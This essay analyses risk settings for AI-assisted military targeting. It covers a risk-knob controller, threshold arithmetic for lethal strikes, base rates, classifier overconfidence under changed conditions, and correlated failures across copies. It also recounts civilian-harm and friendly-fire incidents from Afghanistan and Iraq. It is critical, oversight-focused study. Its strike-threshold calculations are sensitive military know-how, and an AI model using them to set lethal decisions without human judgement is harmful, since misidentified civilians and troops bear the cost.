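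At any knob position, the controller applies one or two cut-offs to the confidence score. The commander is therefore still moving a threshold, but she cannot see where it is. This weakens the case for a knob over a raw threshold. The rules still let one setting adjust several steps of the process together, and an investigator could trace afterwards why a target had skipped a check. A display could also show the current cut-off beside the knob. For example, "Analysts will see every vehicle below 66" would be much more informative than "high".

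### What the two inputs leave out

In the two-input version, the controller has no information about each target's surroundings. The commander is supposed to account for the surroundings when she sets the knob, but one mission can include both crowded and empty ground. With the knob turned up, a tank beside a clinic and a tank in an empty field get the same procedure if they have the same score. Under minimum involvement, the software still estimates the harm to civilians, but a high estimate does not send the target to an analyst.

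With the estimate as a third input, a rule could require a human check whenever the likely harm was high. Until that input is added, the commander would have to protect the clinic with other controls, such as keeping the system out of certain areas.

The confidence score may also cover less than the commander needs to know. The classifier on the sample model card sorts tracked vehicles into six types, including tanks and self-propelled guns, but its developers did not train it to tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones. It could correctly identify one of her own tanks as a tank with a score of 98, and the controller would then reduce the checking because the score was so high. A later step should catch the mistake by comparing the target's position with those of friendly forces, if the position data are up to date.

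The same card requires a human operator to confirm or reject every identification, which rules out minimum involvement whatever the controller's setting. An army that used both the card and the controller would need the card's limits to take precedence. Otherwise, the commander could unknowingly select a procedure that the classifier's developers had excluded.

### The officer at the end

At every risk setting, an officer gives the final authorisation for a strike. The setting changes how much people check beforehand. The officer considers the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and can refuse a target that has passed every earlier step.

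This is an important safeguard, but how much it protects depends on how much time the officer has for each target. Suppose 3,000 targets reach the final authorisation without any earlier human check. If ten officers share them and spend a minute on each, the last target waits about five hours, just as it did with ten analysts, because the queue has moved from the analysts to the officers. If the officers spend ten seconds on each, the wait falls to 50 minutes, but each target gets only ten seconds of human attention in total.

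Lowrance and colleagues foresee a bottleneck here, and recommend giving several targeting officers the authority to approve strikes and letting a busy headquarters pass targets to another. This would shorten the queue without shortening each review, but it would require more qualified officers. The design also depends on those officers catching enough of the software's mistakes, which adding more officers would not ensure.

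An officer also needs to know which procedure a target has been through, because the same picture and recommended weapon may appear after several human checks or none.

An autonomous weapon would have no such officer. Under minimum involvement, it would attack whatever the classifier identified, without anyone looking first. Under moderate involvement, it would attack by itself whenever confidence was above 95 percent and the estimated likelihood of unintended harm was below 5 percent. The disputed rule in the table would determine whether the weapon attacked a vehicle with a score of 66. Even if that score meant a 66 percent chance that the identification was correct, about a third of such vehicles would be misidentified.

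The knob would then be part of the decision to fire. Lowrance and colleagues rule this out by reserving the last step for a person, but nothing in the controller itself provides that safeguard. A force that moved the controller into an autonomous weapon and kept the old rules would repeat what Patriot's engineers did with Safeguard's logic.

### A design without a trial

Lowrance and colleagues report no experiments. They leave it to future work to test whether the controller speeds up targeting responsibly, and they suggest that a later version might learn its rules instead of using ones people write. A year later, *Trusting AI* still discusses the controller hypothetically, describing what it "would" do.

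A basic trial would not be difficult to design. Researchers could take images whose contents they know and process them in three ways: with a human check on everything, with a single threshold, and with the controller. They could compare how long each method took and how many false positives reached the authorising officer. Without such a comparison, there is no evidence that the controller does better than a well-chosen threshold.

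Lowrance and colleagues also want to study whether people trust the system more when they can adjust the risk. More trust would be an improvement only if the system deserved it. *Trusting AI* itself cites a Korean study in which institutional pressure and support from top management built trust more than the machine's performance did. A risk setting could also raise trust without improving performance, by making commanders feel in control of errors they cannot see.

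### From reliability to "fit"

C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired colonel and philosopher who worked on both the paper and the monograph, has since revised the reasons for trusting such systems. The earlier work based trust mainly on reliability, or how well the software had performed in tests and in use. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) keeps this standard for classifiers but argues that it is inadequate for newer systems that draft plans or predict what the enemy will do.

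A classifier's answer is easier to check than a plan. If a classifier identifies a tank, a person can examine the image, and developers can use any mistake to retrain the software. For this reason, Pfaff (2026) calls the reliability standard "fine for classifier models" in the commentary *From Reliability to Fit*. A plan is hard to judge even after the outcome is known, because a failed plan may still have been the best available and a successful one may have rested on a coincidence in the data.

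*Fighting with Data* opens with an example in which software detects that a group of enemy armoured vehicles is spaced too widely for defence and too irregularly for attack. The staff suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, such as air defences, but no photograph can settle which the enemy intends. They look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support one explanation or the other, and the software updates its analysis as the evidence comes in.

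For such cases, Pfaff proposes asking how well the people, software, data and procedures together fit the environment they work in. He divides fit into three parts. The system should represent the situation accurately and show how uncertain it is, it should produce plausible explanations, and it should improve as results come in. Staff would score these qualities in every round of decisions and watch whether the scores rise or fall.

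In this scheme, the commander's risk tolerance determines how good an explanation must be before she acts on it, whereas in the 2022 design it helped to set how many steps people checked for each detected target. One of the proposed measures compares how useful an explanation is as a guide to action with her threshold for acting, which depends on the risk.

Fit is a more sensible standard than reliability for predictions of enemy intent, but it is much harder to measure. Pfaff suggests having people score how well each explanation accounts for the evidence, so the result depends on the judgement of the same staff who may be trusting the software too much. He acknowledges that the measures are incomplete and that a full assessment is possible only after the commander has acted. The measures do not yet give a controller a number to use for each target.

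The risk setting can reasonably use the software's confidence score when the software is identifying vehicles, but not a language model's confidence in its own prediction of an enemy attack, even if that were also a number between 0 and 1.

In later work, Pfaff accepts that human checks on classifiers slow the process, but he values them where they lead to better retraining. *Trusting AI* had already suggested using analysts' corrections to monitor a classifier. If its scores are accurate, analysts should overturn about 20 percent of the identifications it scores at 80 percent, and a very different rate is a warning. Under minimum involvement, analysts would not review identifications, so the staff would have to keep sending them a random sample of targets. Otherwise, the staff would lose this warning in the battles where they relied on the software most.

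The estimate of unintended harm in the moderate procedure is harder to check than a vehicle identification but easier to check than a prediction of enemy intent. Nobody can check it before the strike, but an army can compare estimates with the actual harm over many strikes. The 5 percent threshold is therefore meaningful only if someone counts the dead and injured afterward.

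## What does a chosen setting mean in expected errors?

A commander who sets a threshold also decides roughly how many wrong strikes to accept. If the software's scores are true probabilities, she can calculate the expected number by adding up each struck object's chance of not being a real target, which is 1 − p for an object with score p. Suppose her guns fire at 100 objects, 60 with a score of 0.99 and 40 with a score of 0.95. She should expect 60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.05 = 2.6 wrong strikes.

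The actual number of errors may be much higher, because a confidence score is often a poor estimate of p and a single software fault can cause errors in many strikes at once.

### From harm to a threshold

A staff can derive a threshold from the harm that each kind of error does. Let F be the harm of striking a wrong object and M the harm of sparing a real target, both in the same unit, such as expected deaths. If the commander strikes, the expected harm is (1 − p) × F. If she holds fire, it is p × M. Striking has the lower expected harm when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

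p > F / (F + M)

In the city, the object might be a bus with 50 people on board, while a mortar team that she spares would kill one soldier on average. F is then 50 and M is 1, so the threshold is 50/51, or 0.98. On a country road, the object might be a van carrying five people. With F at 5 and M still at 1, the threshold drops to 0.83. If enemy tanks are about to overrun her troops and each tank she spares would kill ten soldiers, then F is 5, M is 10, and the threshold is 0.33.

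Under that last threshold, she would fire at vehicles that are probably not tanks. Of 30 vehicles that each have a 0.4 probability of being a tank, about 12 are tanks and 18 are vans. Firing at all of them would kill about 90 civilians, and holding fire would let the enemy kill about 120 soldiers. The formula favours firing because it gives civilian and soldier deaths equal weight and leaves out any moral difference between killing people and failing to stop an enemy from killing them. The law of war also requires a minimum level of certainty, whatever the formula's result. The formula can therefore give a commander a reason to demand more certainty than the law does, but she cannot rely on it alone.

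Its inputs are also uncertain. M depends on whether the tank would have attacked and whether another unit could have stopped it. With F at 5, if the staff put M at 10 when the true figure is 2, they will use a threshold of 0.33 instead of 0.71. The formula also assumes that a correct strike harms no bystanders. If every strike on that spot would kill K bystanders whatever the object turns out to be, the threshold becomes (F + K) / (F + M). With F at 5, M at 10 and K at 3, it rises from 0.33 to 0.53. Once K is as large as M, no degree of certainty makes the strike worthwhile.

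So far the commander has had only two choices, but she can often ask for a human check. According to *ShiftGuard* (2026), Chow studied this "reject option" for pattern recognition and described how refusing more cases reduces errors. Suppose a check always finds the truth, but the delay causes C deaths on average. With F at 5, M at 10 and C at 0.5, she should strike without a check only if the probability of a valid target is above 0.90, and drop the object without a check only if it is below 0.05. She should send everything in between to an analyst. The 0.33 threshold no longer applies, but only because there is time to check. If the delay causes more than about 3.3 deaths, checking is never the best choice under this arithmetic, and the threshold returns to 0.33.

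### The same detector in a city and on a battlefield

All these calculations require p, which a detector's test results do not provide. If a detector finds 95 percent of targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of other objects, how often its alerts are right still depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything it examines.

| | Open battlefield | City |
|---|---|---|
| Objects examined | 1,000 | 1,000 |
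| Real targets | 500 | 20 |
| Targets flagged | 475 | 19 |
| Other objects flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 95% | 28% |

The detector works equally well in both places, but in the city it has 980 chances to produce a false positive and only 20 to find a target, so most of its alerts are wrong. An average alert there does not meet even the 0.33 threshold from the desperate case. For 95 percent of its alerts to be correct again, the detector could flag at most one of the 980 other objects instead of 49.

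Confidence scores have the same problem. Suppose developers tuned the scores on a test set in which half the objects were targets, so that a score of 0.95 meant odds of 19 to 1 that an object was a target. In the city, non-targets outnumber targets by 49 to 1, so the same score means odds of 19 to 49, which is again a 28 percent chance. A commander who keeps the same risk setting when she moves from the battlefield to the city therefore accepts a much higher risk.

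The staff can correct the scores if they know the new base rate, but the software then declines more cases. *Available Guardrails* (2026) measured this effect in software that sorts requests to an automated assistant and declines those it is unsure about. When 30 percent of the requests were of a kind the software could not handle, only 75.3 percent of its accepted answers were right. Correcting for the exact new mix raised this to 93.5 percent, but the software then answered only 45.5 percent of requests. In a city at war, nobody knows the exact mix, and the enemy can change it overnight.

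Independent evidence helps more. Suppose a different kind of sensor, with the same error rates, examines the city's 68 alerts. It confirms about 18 of the 19 targets and wrongly confirms two or three of the 49 other objects, so about 88 percent of the remaining alerts are right. This works only if the two sensors make their mistakes on different objects, so running similar software over the same photograph would add much less.

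### Why the scores are often too high

A classifier is calibrated if it is right about 80 percent of the time when its score is 0.8, and likewise for other scores. The way a neural network calculates its scores does not guarantee this. The network first produces a raw number for each label. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total. Raw numbers of 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 0 for "bus" become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. These look like probabilities, but *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) warns that they need not be well calibrated, and gives an example in which they are too close to 0 and 1.

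Training tends to push the scores up. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025) explains in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* that developers usually train a classifier to minimise a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. Raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010, so training can keep increasing the network's confidence on pictures it already gets right. On new pictures, confidence may stay high while accuracy drops. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) cites 2017 work in which Guo and colleagues described the overconfidence of modern networks.

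The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw numbers by one constant before the softmax step. In the example, dividing by 2 lowers the score for "tank" from 0.87 to 0.67 and leaves "tank" as the answer. Engineers choose the constant by testing the classifier on labelled pictures it was not trained on.

Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, compared such remedies on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles. Temperature scaling worked best of the conventional methods, while two others helped little or made the scores worse. When data are scarce, the result can depend heavily on the engineer's choices. With a tenth of the training images, one method left an average gap of 0.30 between confidence and accuracy, but changing one parameter reduced the gap to 0.06.

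Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. A program that gave every object in the city a score of 0.02 for "target" would be perfectly calibrated, since 2 percent of the objects are targets, but it would not help anyone find the targets.

### New ground, bad weather and camouflage

Engineers calibrate a classifier on pictures they already have. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested how 16 image models perform when conditions change, by adding five levels of simulated cloud to satellite and aerial pictures. On clear pictures, the models identified the scene correctly 84 percent of the time, and their confidence differed from their accuracy by about four percentage points. Accuracy fell to 34 percent at the middle level of cloud and 15 percent at the heaviest.

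Nearly all the models remained far too confident under the heaviest cloud, which covered the whole picture. Nobody could expect accurate answers in those conditions, but an analyst would know that she could not see the ground. The gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, depending on the model. Temperature scaling, which the researchers had tuned on clear pictures, made no difference. A buyer could not have avoided the problem by choosing the model with the best calibration on clear pictures, because that ranking had almost no relation to the ranking under cloud. The figures show how far confidence can exceed accuracy, but they do not predict how a vehicle detector would do, because the cloud was artificial and the task was to classify scenes.

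Better models may reduce the problem. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Wiles and colleagues in which larger models trained on more data tended to be more accurate and better calibrated on unfamiliar data. Training on more specialised images may not help, since Lehmann and colleagues found more overconfidence in models trained on satellite and aerial images than in models trained on ordinary photographs. The two groups of models also differed in size and design, so the cause is uncertain.

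Some of the clearest measurements for vehicles come from radar. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network that identified the ten types of military vehicle in the MSTAR dataset with 99.1 percent accuracy. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every picture, where the vehicle was, and retrained the network. It still got 73.3 percent right using only the ground around the edge, so the pictures of each type evidently had something in common besides the vehicle.

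Shaya used a newer collection, with 40 types of civilian vehicle, to test how much accuracy a network loses by relying on the background. A network trained on two simple kinds of terrain scored 96.8 percent there and 22.8 percent in three new, more cluttered scenes. With the background hidden in both training and testing, it scored 30.8 percent in the new scenes, so the background had caused some of the errors. Telling 40 similar civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling a tank from a bus, so a fielded system might lose much less accuracy. But an army that tested only on familiar terrain would have had no warning of the drop.

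Accuracy also depends on the viewing angle. With a fixed amount of training data, average accuracy was 57 percent when the radar's downward angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest angle in training, and 26 percent when it differed by 45 degrees. Shaya also left ten vehicle types out of the training pictures at the test angle while including the other 30. At the largest difference in angle, the network recognised 9 percent of the pictures of those ten types and labelled 89.5 percent as one of the other 30.

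Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications. The experiment counted labels and did not report scores, but there is good reason to expect high ones, because softmax divides a total of 1 among the labels it has. If the only labels are "tank", "truck" and "bus", a combine harvester has to be labelled as one of them, and its tracks may give "tank" by far the highest score. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) measured the effect with pictures of birds. The classifier wrongly accepted 16 percent of all birds of unknown species as known ones, but among those it classified with a confidence of at least 0.9, it wrongly accepted 44 percent. Good accuracy on familiar types offers little reassurance. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) found that, in radar pictures of ships, such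 accuracy did not go together with an ability to notice unfamiliar types.

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. On a standard measure that combines finding a vehicle with naming it, the detector's score fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100 when the vehicles were camouflaged. Using an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures raised the score to 69.9, with the largest gain for branches and foliage. The same training lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9 against multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering that the generator drew badly. The pictures were taken close up from the ground, and people could usually see the vehicle clearly, so the difficulty was mostly in telling similar types apart.

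Even finding the vehicle can be hard from the air. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detectors on new military footage from France and Norway. All of them performed poorly on small objects seen from drones, and more training on civilian drone footage helped only a little. The researchers conclude that an army still needs training images from its own domain.

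A poor video link might also raise the risk. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), researchers gave Google's Gemini only a third of a video's frames, and its confidence fell only modestly. The questions weren't about targeting, but a commander with an unreliable drone feed would want the confidence scores to fall when footage is missing.

### Systems that decline to answer

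One way to reduce a system's errors is to let it decline the hard cases, which engineers call selective classification. They judge such a system by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and by its error rate on those answers. A stricter threshold for answering normally lowers both coverage and the error rate.

Some methods also guarantee, with a chosen degree of certainty, that the true error rate is below a set limit. Engineers test a series of thresholds, from the strictest to the loosest, on labelled examples that they did not use for training. They keep the loosest threshold for which the results still support this guarantee.

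Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, calculate how many examples are needed to guarantee an error rate. If α is the highest acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee is false, the minimum is ln δ / ln(1 − α), even if the system makes no mistakes. When δ is 5 percent, this is roughly 3 divided by α. A limit of 10 percent takes at least 29 examples, a limit of 1 percent takes 299, and a limit of 0.1 percent takes 2,995. The examples have to be independent, so a thousand frames of the same tank on the same road do not count as a thousand examples. An army that wanted a 1 percent guarantee for snow would need about 300 separate cases in snow, and more if the system got any of them wrong.

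Strict limits also greatly reduce coverage. Patel and Jung tested software that detects cars with lidar, a laser sensor. The thresholds that still met a 1 percent limit after conditions changed kept at most 29 percent of the correct detections. If a driverless car or a gun crew relied on such software, it would have discarded most of the real objects or referred them to a person.

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. In the procedure Pourkamali-Anaraki describes, engineers take, say, 99 labelled test pictures and subtract the classifier's score for each picture's true label from 1. For a 90 percent guarantee, they sort the results and take the 90th smallest. If that value is 0.92, the set for a new picture contains every label with a score of at least 0.08. The vehicle with 0.80 for "tank" and 0.10 for "school bus" would get the set "tank or school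 bus", which is a signal to have someone look at it.

The guarantee is that the set will contain the true label for at least 90 percent of new pictures on average. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that this does not extend to subgroups. If a city has 1,000 vehicles and 20 are school buses, the software could leave "school bus" out of the set for all 20 and still be right for 98 percent of vehicles. The guarantee also does not mean that 90 percent of the vehicles with only "tank" in their set are tanks, because that share again depends on the base rate.

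### Why the guarantees fail when conditions change

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the test examples. Patel and Jung chose a threshold in clear weather to keep wrong detections below 10 percent of those the system accepted. When they used the same threshold in rain, where this assumption does not hold, the share of wrong detections rose from 9 to 17 percent.

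In rain, 42 percent of the detector's detections were wrong before the threshold was applied, against 33 percent in clear weather, so more bad ones got past the same threshold. This is the base-rate problem again, since the detector had not become worse at telling good detections from bad ones. The evidence is weaker than it appears, however, because many frames came from the same drives. When Patel and Jung counted each recording as one example, only 5 of their 240 tests were conclusive, and none of the five showed a broken limit.

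Accuracy suffers more when similar inputs begin to have different correct answers, as might happen if civilians started driving a type of truck that only the army had used before. *Available Guardrails* simulated this kind of change. When the change was small, new labelled examples restored most of the accuracy, but coverage fell by about half. When it was twice as large, the recalibrated system declined every case. Monitoring was also slow, and after 2,000 test cases it had detected an even smaller change only 11.3 percent of the time.

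Declining uncertain cases also stops helping if the software gives high confidence to its wrong answers. Lehmann and colleagues found that as cloud cover increased, removing the least confident tenth of answers eventually gave no improvement. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports the same tendency in several tests, including one with cancer images from a different hospital, and describes such systems as "over-confidently wrong". In its tests, temperature scaling improved calibration but did not make the system better at choosing which cases to decline.

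*Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises theoretical results showing that no method can guarantee its performance under every possible change in conditions unless it makes assumptions about the change or sometimes refuses to act. A commander therefore cannot have a system that always answers and is reliable everywhere. She can have a guarantee for conditions that resemble the tests, or a system that often declines to answer.

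She can still use information other than the confidence score. The radar's angle is always known, so Shaya suggests sending a picture to an analyst whenever the angle is far from any in the training pictures of the candidate vehicle. The same approach would work for snow, heavy cloud or a new region. It requires only a record of the conditions in which the developers tested the software, and it does not rely on the confidence score dropping when conditions are unfamiliar. It would miss changes that nobody thought to record, such as a new style of camouflage.

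### One mistake in many copies

Copies of the same software tend to make the same mistakes, but the calculations so far have treated errors as independent. Suppose 100 crews each have an independent 1 percent chance of striking a wrong object. The expected number of wrong strikes is one, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in a million. Now suppose 100 identical weapons have a 1 percent chance of sharing a flaw that makes them all strike wrong objects. The expected number is still one, so a commander who looked only at the average would not see that there is now a 99 percent chance of no wrong strikes and a 1 percent chance of a hundred.

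Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, makes this problem central to the case for caution. His main concern is how much damage a failing system can do before a person corrects it. That depends on how destructive the weapon is, how fast it strikes, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to notice and stop it. Because a flaw in one copy is probably in all of them, Scharre adds up the potential damage across every copy in use at the time.

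The HARM and the Harpy are both missiles that home in on radars. The American HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator has already chosen, while the Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and attack a radar that nobody has picked out. If both had the same faulty seeker, the Harpy would be more likely to come across a wrong target, though each missile could hit only one. A reusable drone that carried several missiles and needed no approval could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles. If it had to ask a person before each shot, that person might not prevent the first mistake but could stop the rest.

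Shared faults occur in military equipment. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computer systems all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had missed the problem, and having eight aircraft offered no protection because they all ran the same software.

A commander can estimate how much harm a flaw could do by counting the strikes that would take place before anyone noticed it. Suppose 40 autonomous weapons each strike three times an hour, a flaw makes one strike in ten wrong, and it takes two hours to discover the flaw and halt the weapons. They would make 240 strikes in that time, 24 of them wrong. Discovering the flaw in one hour would halve the number of wrong strikes. Pausing after the first 20 strikes to check what they had hit would reduce it to about two. Raising the threshold might not help, because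 such a flaw can give the wrong objects very high scores.

Scharre argues that people are less prone to mass failure because they differ, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. This is true of momentary slips but less true of learned mistakes. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all practised the same drills and trusted the same classification rules. An advantage of identical software is that engineers who find a fault can correct every copy at once. Until they find it, the harm grows with each strike, and how soon they find it depends on whether anyone examines what earlier strikes hit.

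## When do surroundings and mission justify more or less risk?

The numbers used to set a threshold depend on where a commander is fighting and why. The usual view is that she should accept less risk of a wrong strike in a counter-insurgency campaign or a crowded city than in a battle on open ground or when the enemy is about to overrun her troops.

CNA (2018), a research organisation that does analysis for the US Navy, supports much of this view. Urban insurgents without uniforms are among the hardest targets for an autonomous weapon to tell from civilians. Under water or in air defence, a weapon will meet few civilians or can distinguish them easily. CNA suggests that armed forces could learn from the easier settings before trying harder ones. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, similarly thinks that autonomous weapons may work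 at high altitude or on the open ocean but opposes them in close combat on the ground.

The view is a reasonable starting point, but "city" and "open ground" each stand for several conditions that do not always occur together.

### Civilians and clutter

The software or its users may mistake civilians near a target for the target itself, or a strike on a correctly identified target may kill them. Analysts found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, according to CNA, although people often assume that most civilian casualties come from strikes on correctly identified targets. A perfect classifier could therefore have prevented at most about half of the casualties in Afghanistan. The rest depended on the choice of weapon, the timing and what the attackers knew about who else was there.

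Clutter makes targets harder to identify. Ramos contrasts the sky, where little can confuse a sensor, with a street full of rubble and burned-out vehicles, where the enemy is also trying to blend in. Someone at an upstairs window could be hanging out washing or getting ready to shoot.

A city usually has both civilians and clutter, but a block that everyone left weeks ago has only clutter. Our commander's software will make many mistakes there, and most of them will waste a shell on a wreck. She can accept a lower threshold than in an inhabited street, provided the block is empty. This is hard to confirm from the air, because people who stay behind in a war tend to shelter in cellars. A field at harvest time is the opposite case, because the view is clear but civilians are present.

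### Mistakes on open ground

Several of the misidentifications CNA describes happened far from any city. In May 2011, US soldiers at an observation post in the mountains of Kunar, in eastern Afghanistan, saw four people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. The enemy had attacked the post every day that week and had used a position near that ridge before. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. It killed one girl and wounded four others, aged 6 to 17. They had been cutting grass for their animals with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

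The soldiers had a clear line of sight and few other people to confuse with the enemy, but their expectation of an attack misled them. In another case from February 2010, snipers were looking for the men who had just fired on an Afghan army vehicle. They shot a man who was climbing out of a ditch with something in his hand, and he turned out to be a local farmer.

Refugees on a road or soldiers walking across a field to surrender would present the same problem. An instruction to accept more risk "in the open" would apply to all of these people. A commander who wants to use it needs evidence that no civilians are on that particular ground at that hour, and flat terrain does not show this.

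### People and recognisable machines

CNA lists missiles, combat aircraft and armoured vehicles as targets that are relatively easy to tell from civilian objects. Whether a person is a lawful target often depends on what they are doing or intend to do, which an image may not show. Several times, US troops in Afghanistan killed someone who seemed to be threatening them and learned afterwards that the person was mentally ill or impaired.

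Commanders have good reason to accept less risk when the target is a person. A classifier can learn to recognize a rifle, but commanders can't tell from a high score for "rifle" whether its owner is a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his sheep. Training the classifier on more pictures of rifles would not solve this problem. They can infer more from a high score for "tank", although they still can't tell whose tank it is or who is standing beside it.

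### Time to decide

More time allows more checks, but it helps only if what people learn reaches the person who decides.

In February 2010, a US special forces team in Uruzgan, in southern Afghanistan, was waiting for daylight when it received intelligence that the enemy would attack. A Predator drone found two vehicles driving towards the team and tracked the vehicles for about three and a half hours, during which a third joined them. The convoy changed direction several times, stopped to let the passengers pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the team. Image analysts watching the video reported seeing children. The drone crew, who relayed the analysts' observations, described the vehicles in more threatening terms, and the troops on the ground never heard about the children. Helicopters then fired on the convoy as an immediate threat, causing 23 civilian casualties.

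In Uruzgan, a control system that measured only the time available would have shown hours to spare, but the people making the decision believed they had none. Whether the threat is actually approaching matters for a risk setting, and here the vehicles had been driving away.

CNA also reports that drones in Afghanistan had civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, despite their sharp cameras and small weapons. It attributes this partly to a complicated chain of command that shared information poorly, and partly to forces accepting inadequate procedures because they believed drones were precise. The finding covers only one period of one war, but it is a reason not to raise the risk setting because a weapon is accurate.

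### Troops about to be overrun

Few people would object to a commander acting on less certainty to save troops who are about to be overrun. But the troops' danger doesn't make target identification more certain, and a desperate fight often makes it less certain because the two sides get closer together and units lose track of one another.

This happened at Nasiriyah, in southern Iraq, on 23 March 2003. One company of US Marines ran into an ambush, turned into side streets to avoid it and got stuck in mud. It called for emergency air support without knowing that another Marine company had already crossed a bridge to the north. The pilots of the A-10 attack aircraft that responded were told that no friendly forces were beyond the bridge. They attacked at least eight times, and when the northern company tried to retreat across the bridge, the Marines on the other side told the pilots to stop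 it from crossing. The attacks lasted about 20 minutes and killed at least ten Marines, by CNA's account.

An emergency makes delay more harmful but can also make a check more useful, and the calculation from the previous section can include both effects. Suppose there are 50 tanks in front of our commander's guns, 40 of them the enemy's and ten her own. The software recognises tanks perfectly but cannot distinguish her tanks from the enemy's, so each has a 0.8 probability of being an enemy tank. Hitting one of hers would kill four soldiers, so firing without a check would kill an average of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 of her soldiers per tank. If it takes ten seconds to compare a tank's position with the reported positions of her own, and this delay would lead to fewer than 0.8 deaths, she should check even in the emergency. Before the two sides were mixed together, the same check would have found nothing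 and any delay would have been wasted.

Ramos describes a similar error on a mountain ridge in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. The three sources agreed, but they could all have been right that the enemy was nearby and still wrong about the exact location.

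### One's own troops near the target

In the 2003 Iraq campaign, the most recent high-intensity war in CNA's analysis, enemy fighters were easier to tell from civilians than in Afghanistan, because most of the Iraqi army wore uniforms, used military equipment and stayed away from populated areas. Some Iraqi forces did fight without uniforms or use human shields. Friendly fire caused 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17 percent. The conditions that supposedly justify more risk thus reduced the danger of mistaking civilians for combatants but left the danger of friendly fire.

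Caution towards civilians can increase the danger to friendly troops. Near Basra on 28 March 2003, two American pilots saw a convoy with orange markings and asked whether these might be the panels that identified friendly vehicles. Their controller replied that no friendly forces were near. The pilots decided that the orange objects were rockets and attacked before the convoy could reach a village, to avoid hitting civilians there. The vehicles were British, and the attack killed one soldier and wounded four. If the convoy had been Iraqi, waiting might have put the villagers at risk, so a single scale from "cautious" to "bold" would not have settled whether to attack or wait.

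Unlike civilians, friendly troops can cooperate by carrying identification equipment and reporting their positions. CNA considers this one reason US forces reduced friendly fire sooner than civilian casualties. A commander can therefore insist on a quick position check near her own units even when an analyst has no time to study the picture, but the position data will not show civilians such as farmers and refugees.

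### What happened when Afghanistan's rules became stricter

The best evidence that caution doesn't always make operations slower and less successful comes from the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. If it always did, commanders in a hard fight would have a strong case for being less cautious.

Several early attempts to reduce civilian casualties failed. Afghan President Hamid Karzai obtained rules for approving operations in 2005, and ISAF's commander issued a directive in 2007 and rewrote it in 2008, but incidents with many deaths continued. One at Bala Balouk in May 2009 killed at least 26 civilians by American estimates. General Stanley McChrystal, who then took command, concluded that such deaths were undermining the whole mission and put much more weight on protecting Afghans.

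Under McChrystal, ISAF changed how it prepared operations as well as what it allowed. Planners looked for likely causes of civilian harm in advance and worked out alternatives. For example, they would place snipers in key positions so that troops who came under fire would have less need to call in artillery or bombs. Units also spent more time observing the "pattern of life", what people in an area normally do, so that they were less likely to mistake routine activity for preparations to attack. ISAF also improved its training and guidance.

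ISAF caused fewer civilian casualties over time. CNA reports that the available data showed no apparent loss of effectiveness and no increase in friendly casualties, and that effectiveness improved in some settings. It attributes this to soldiers having fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment, because staff had done some of the work earlier.

CNA bases this finding on a 2010 study by Sarah Sewall and Larry Lewis and a 2013 study by Lewis, which reviewed military operations and incidents. The evidence is limited because CNA gives the overall result without yearly figures, so a reader cannot see how large the fall was or how it lined up with changes in the fighting. ISAF also introduced many measures at about the same time, and nobody assigned some units to the new rules and others to the old ones. "No apparent cost" means only that analysts found none in their data, which could miss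 an attack by an insurgent who had escaped months earlier because a patrol held its fire.

How far the result applies to a war between large armies is also uncertain. In a counter-insurgency, civilian deaths can turn the population against the force, so protecting civilians serves the mission, and staff may have days to observe one compound. A commander facing thousands of targets a day, many of them about to shoot at her troops, would not have that time, and where no civilians are present, extra care would not bring the same benefit. CNA notes that US forces applied the lessons to their campaign against Islamic State from its start, but it does not report a comparable measurement for that campaign.

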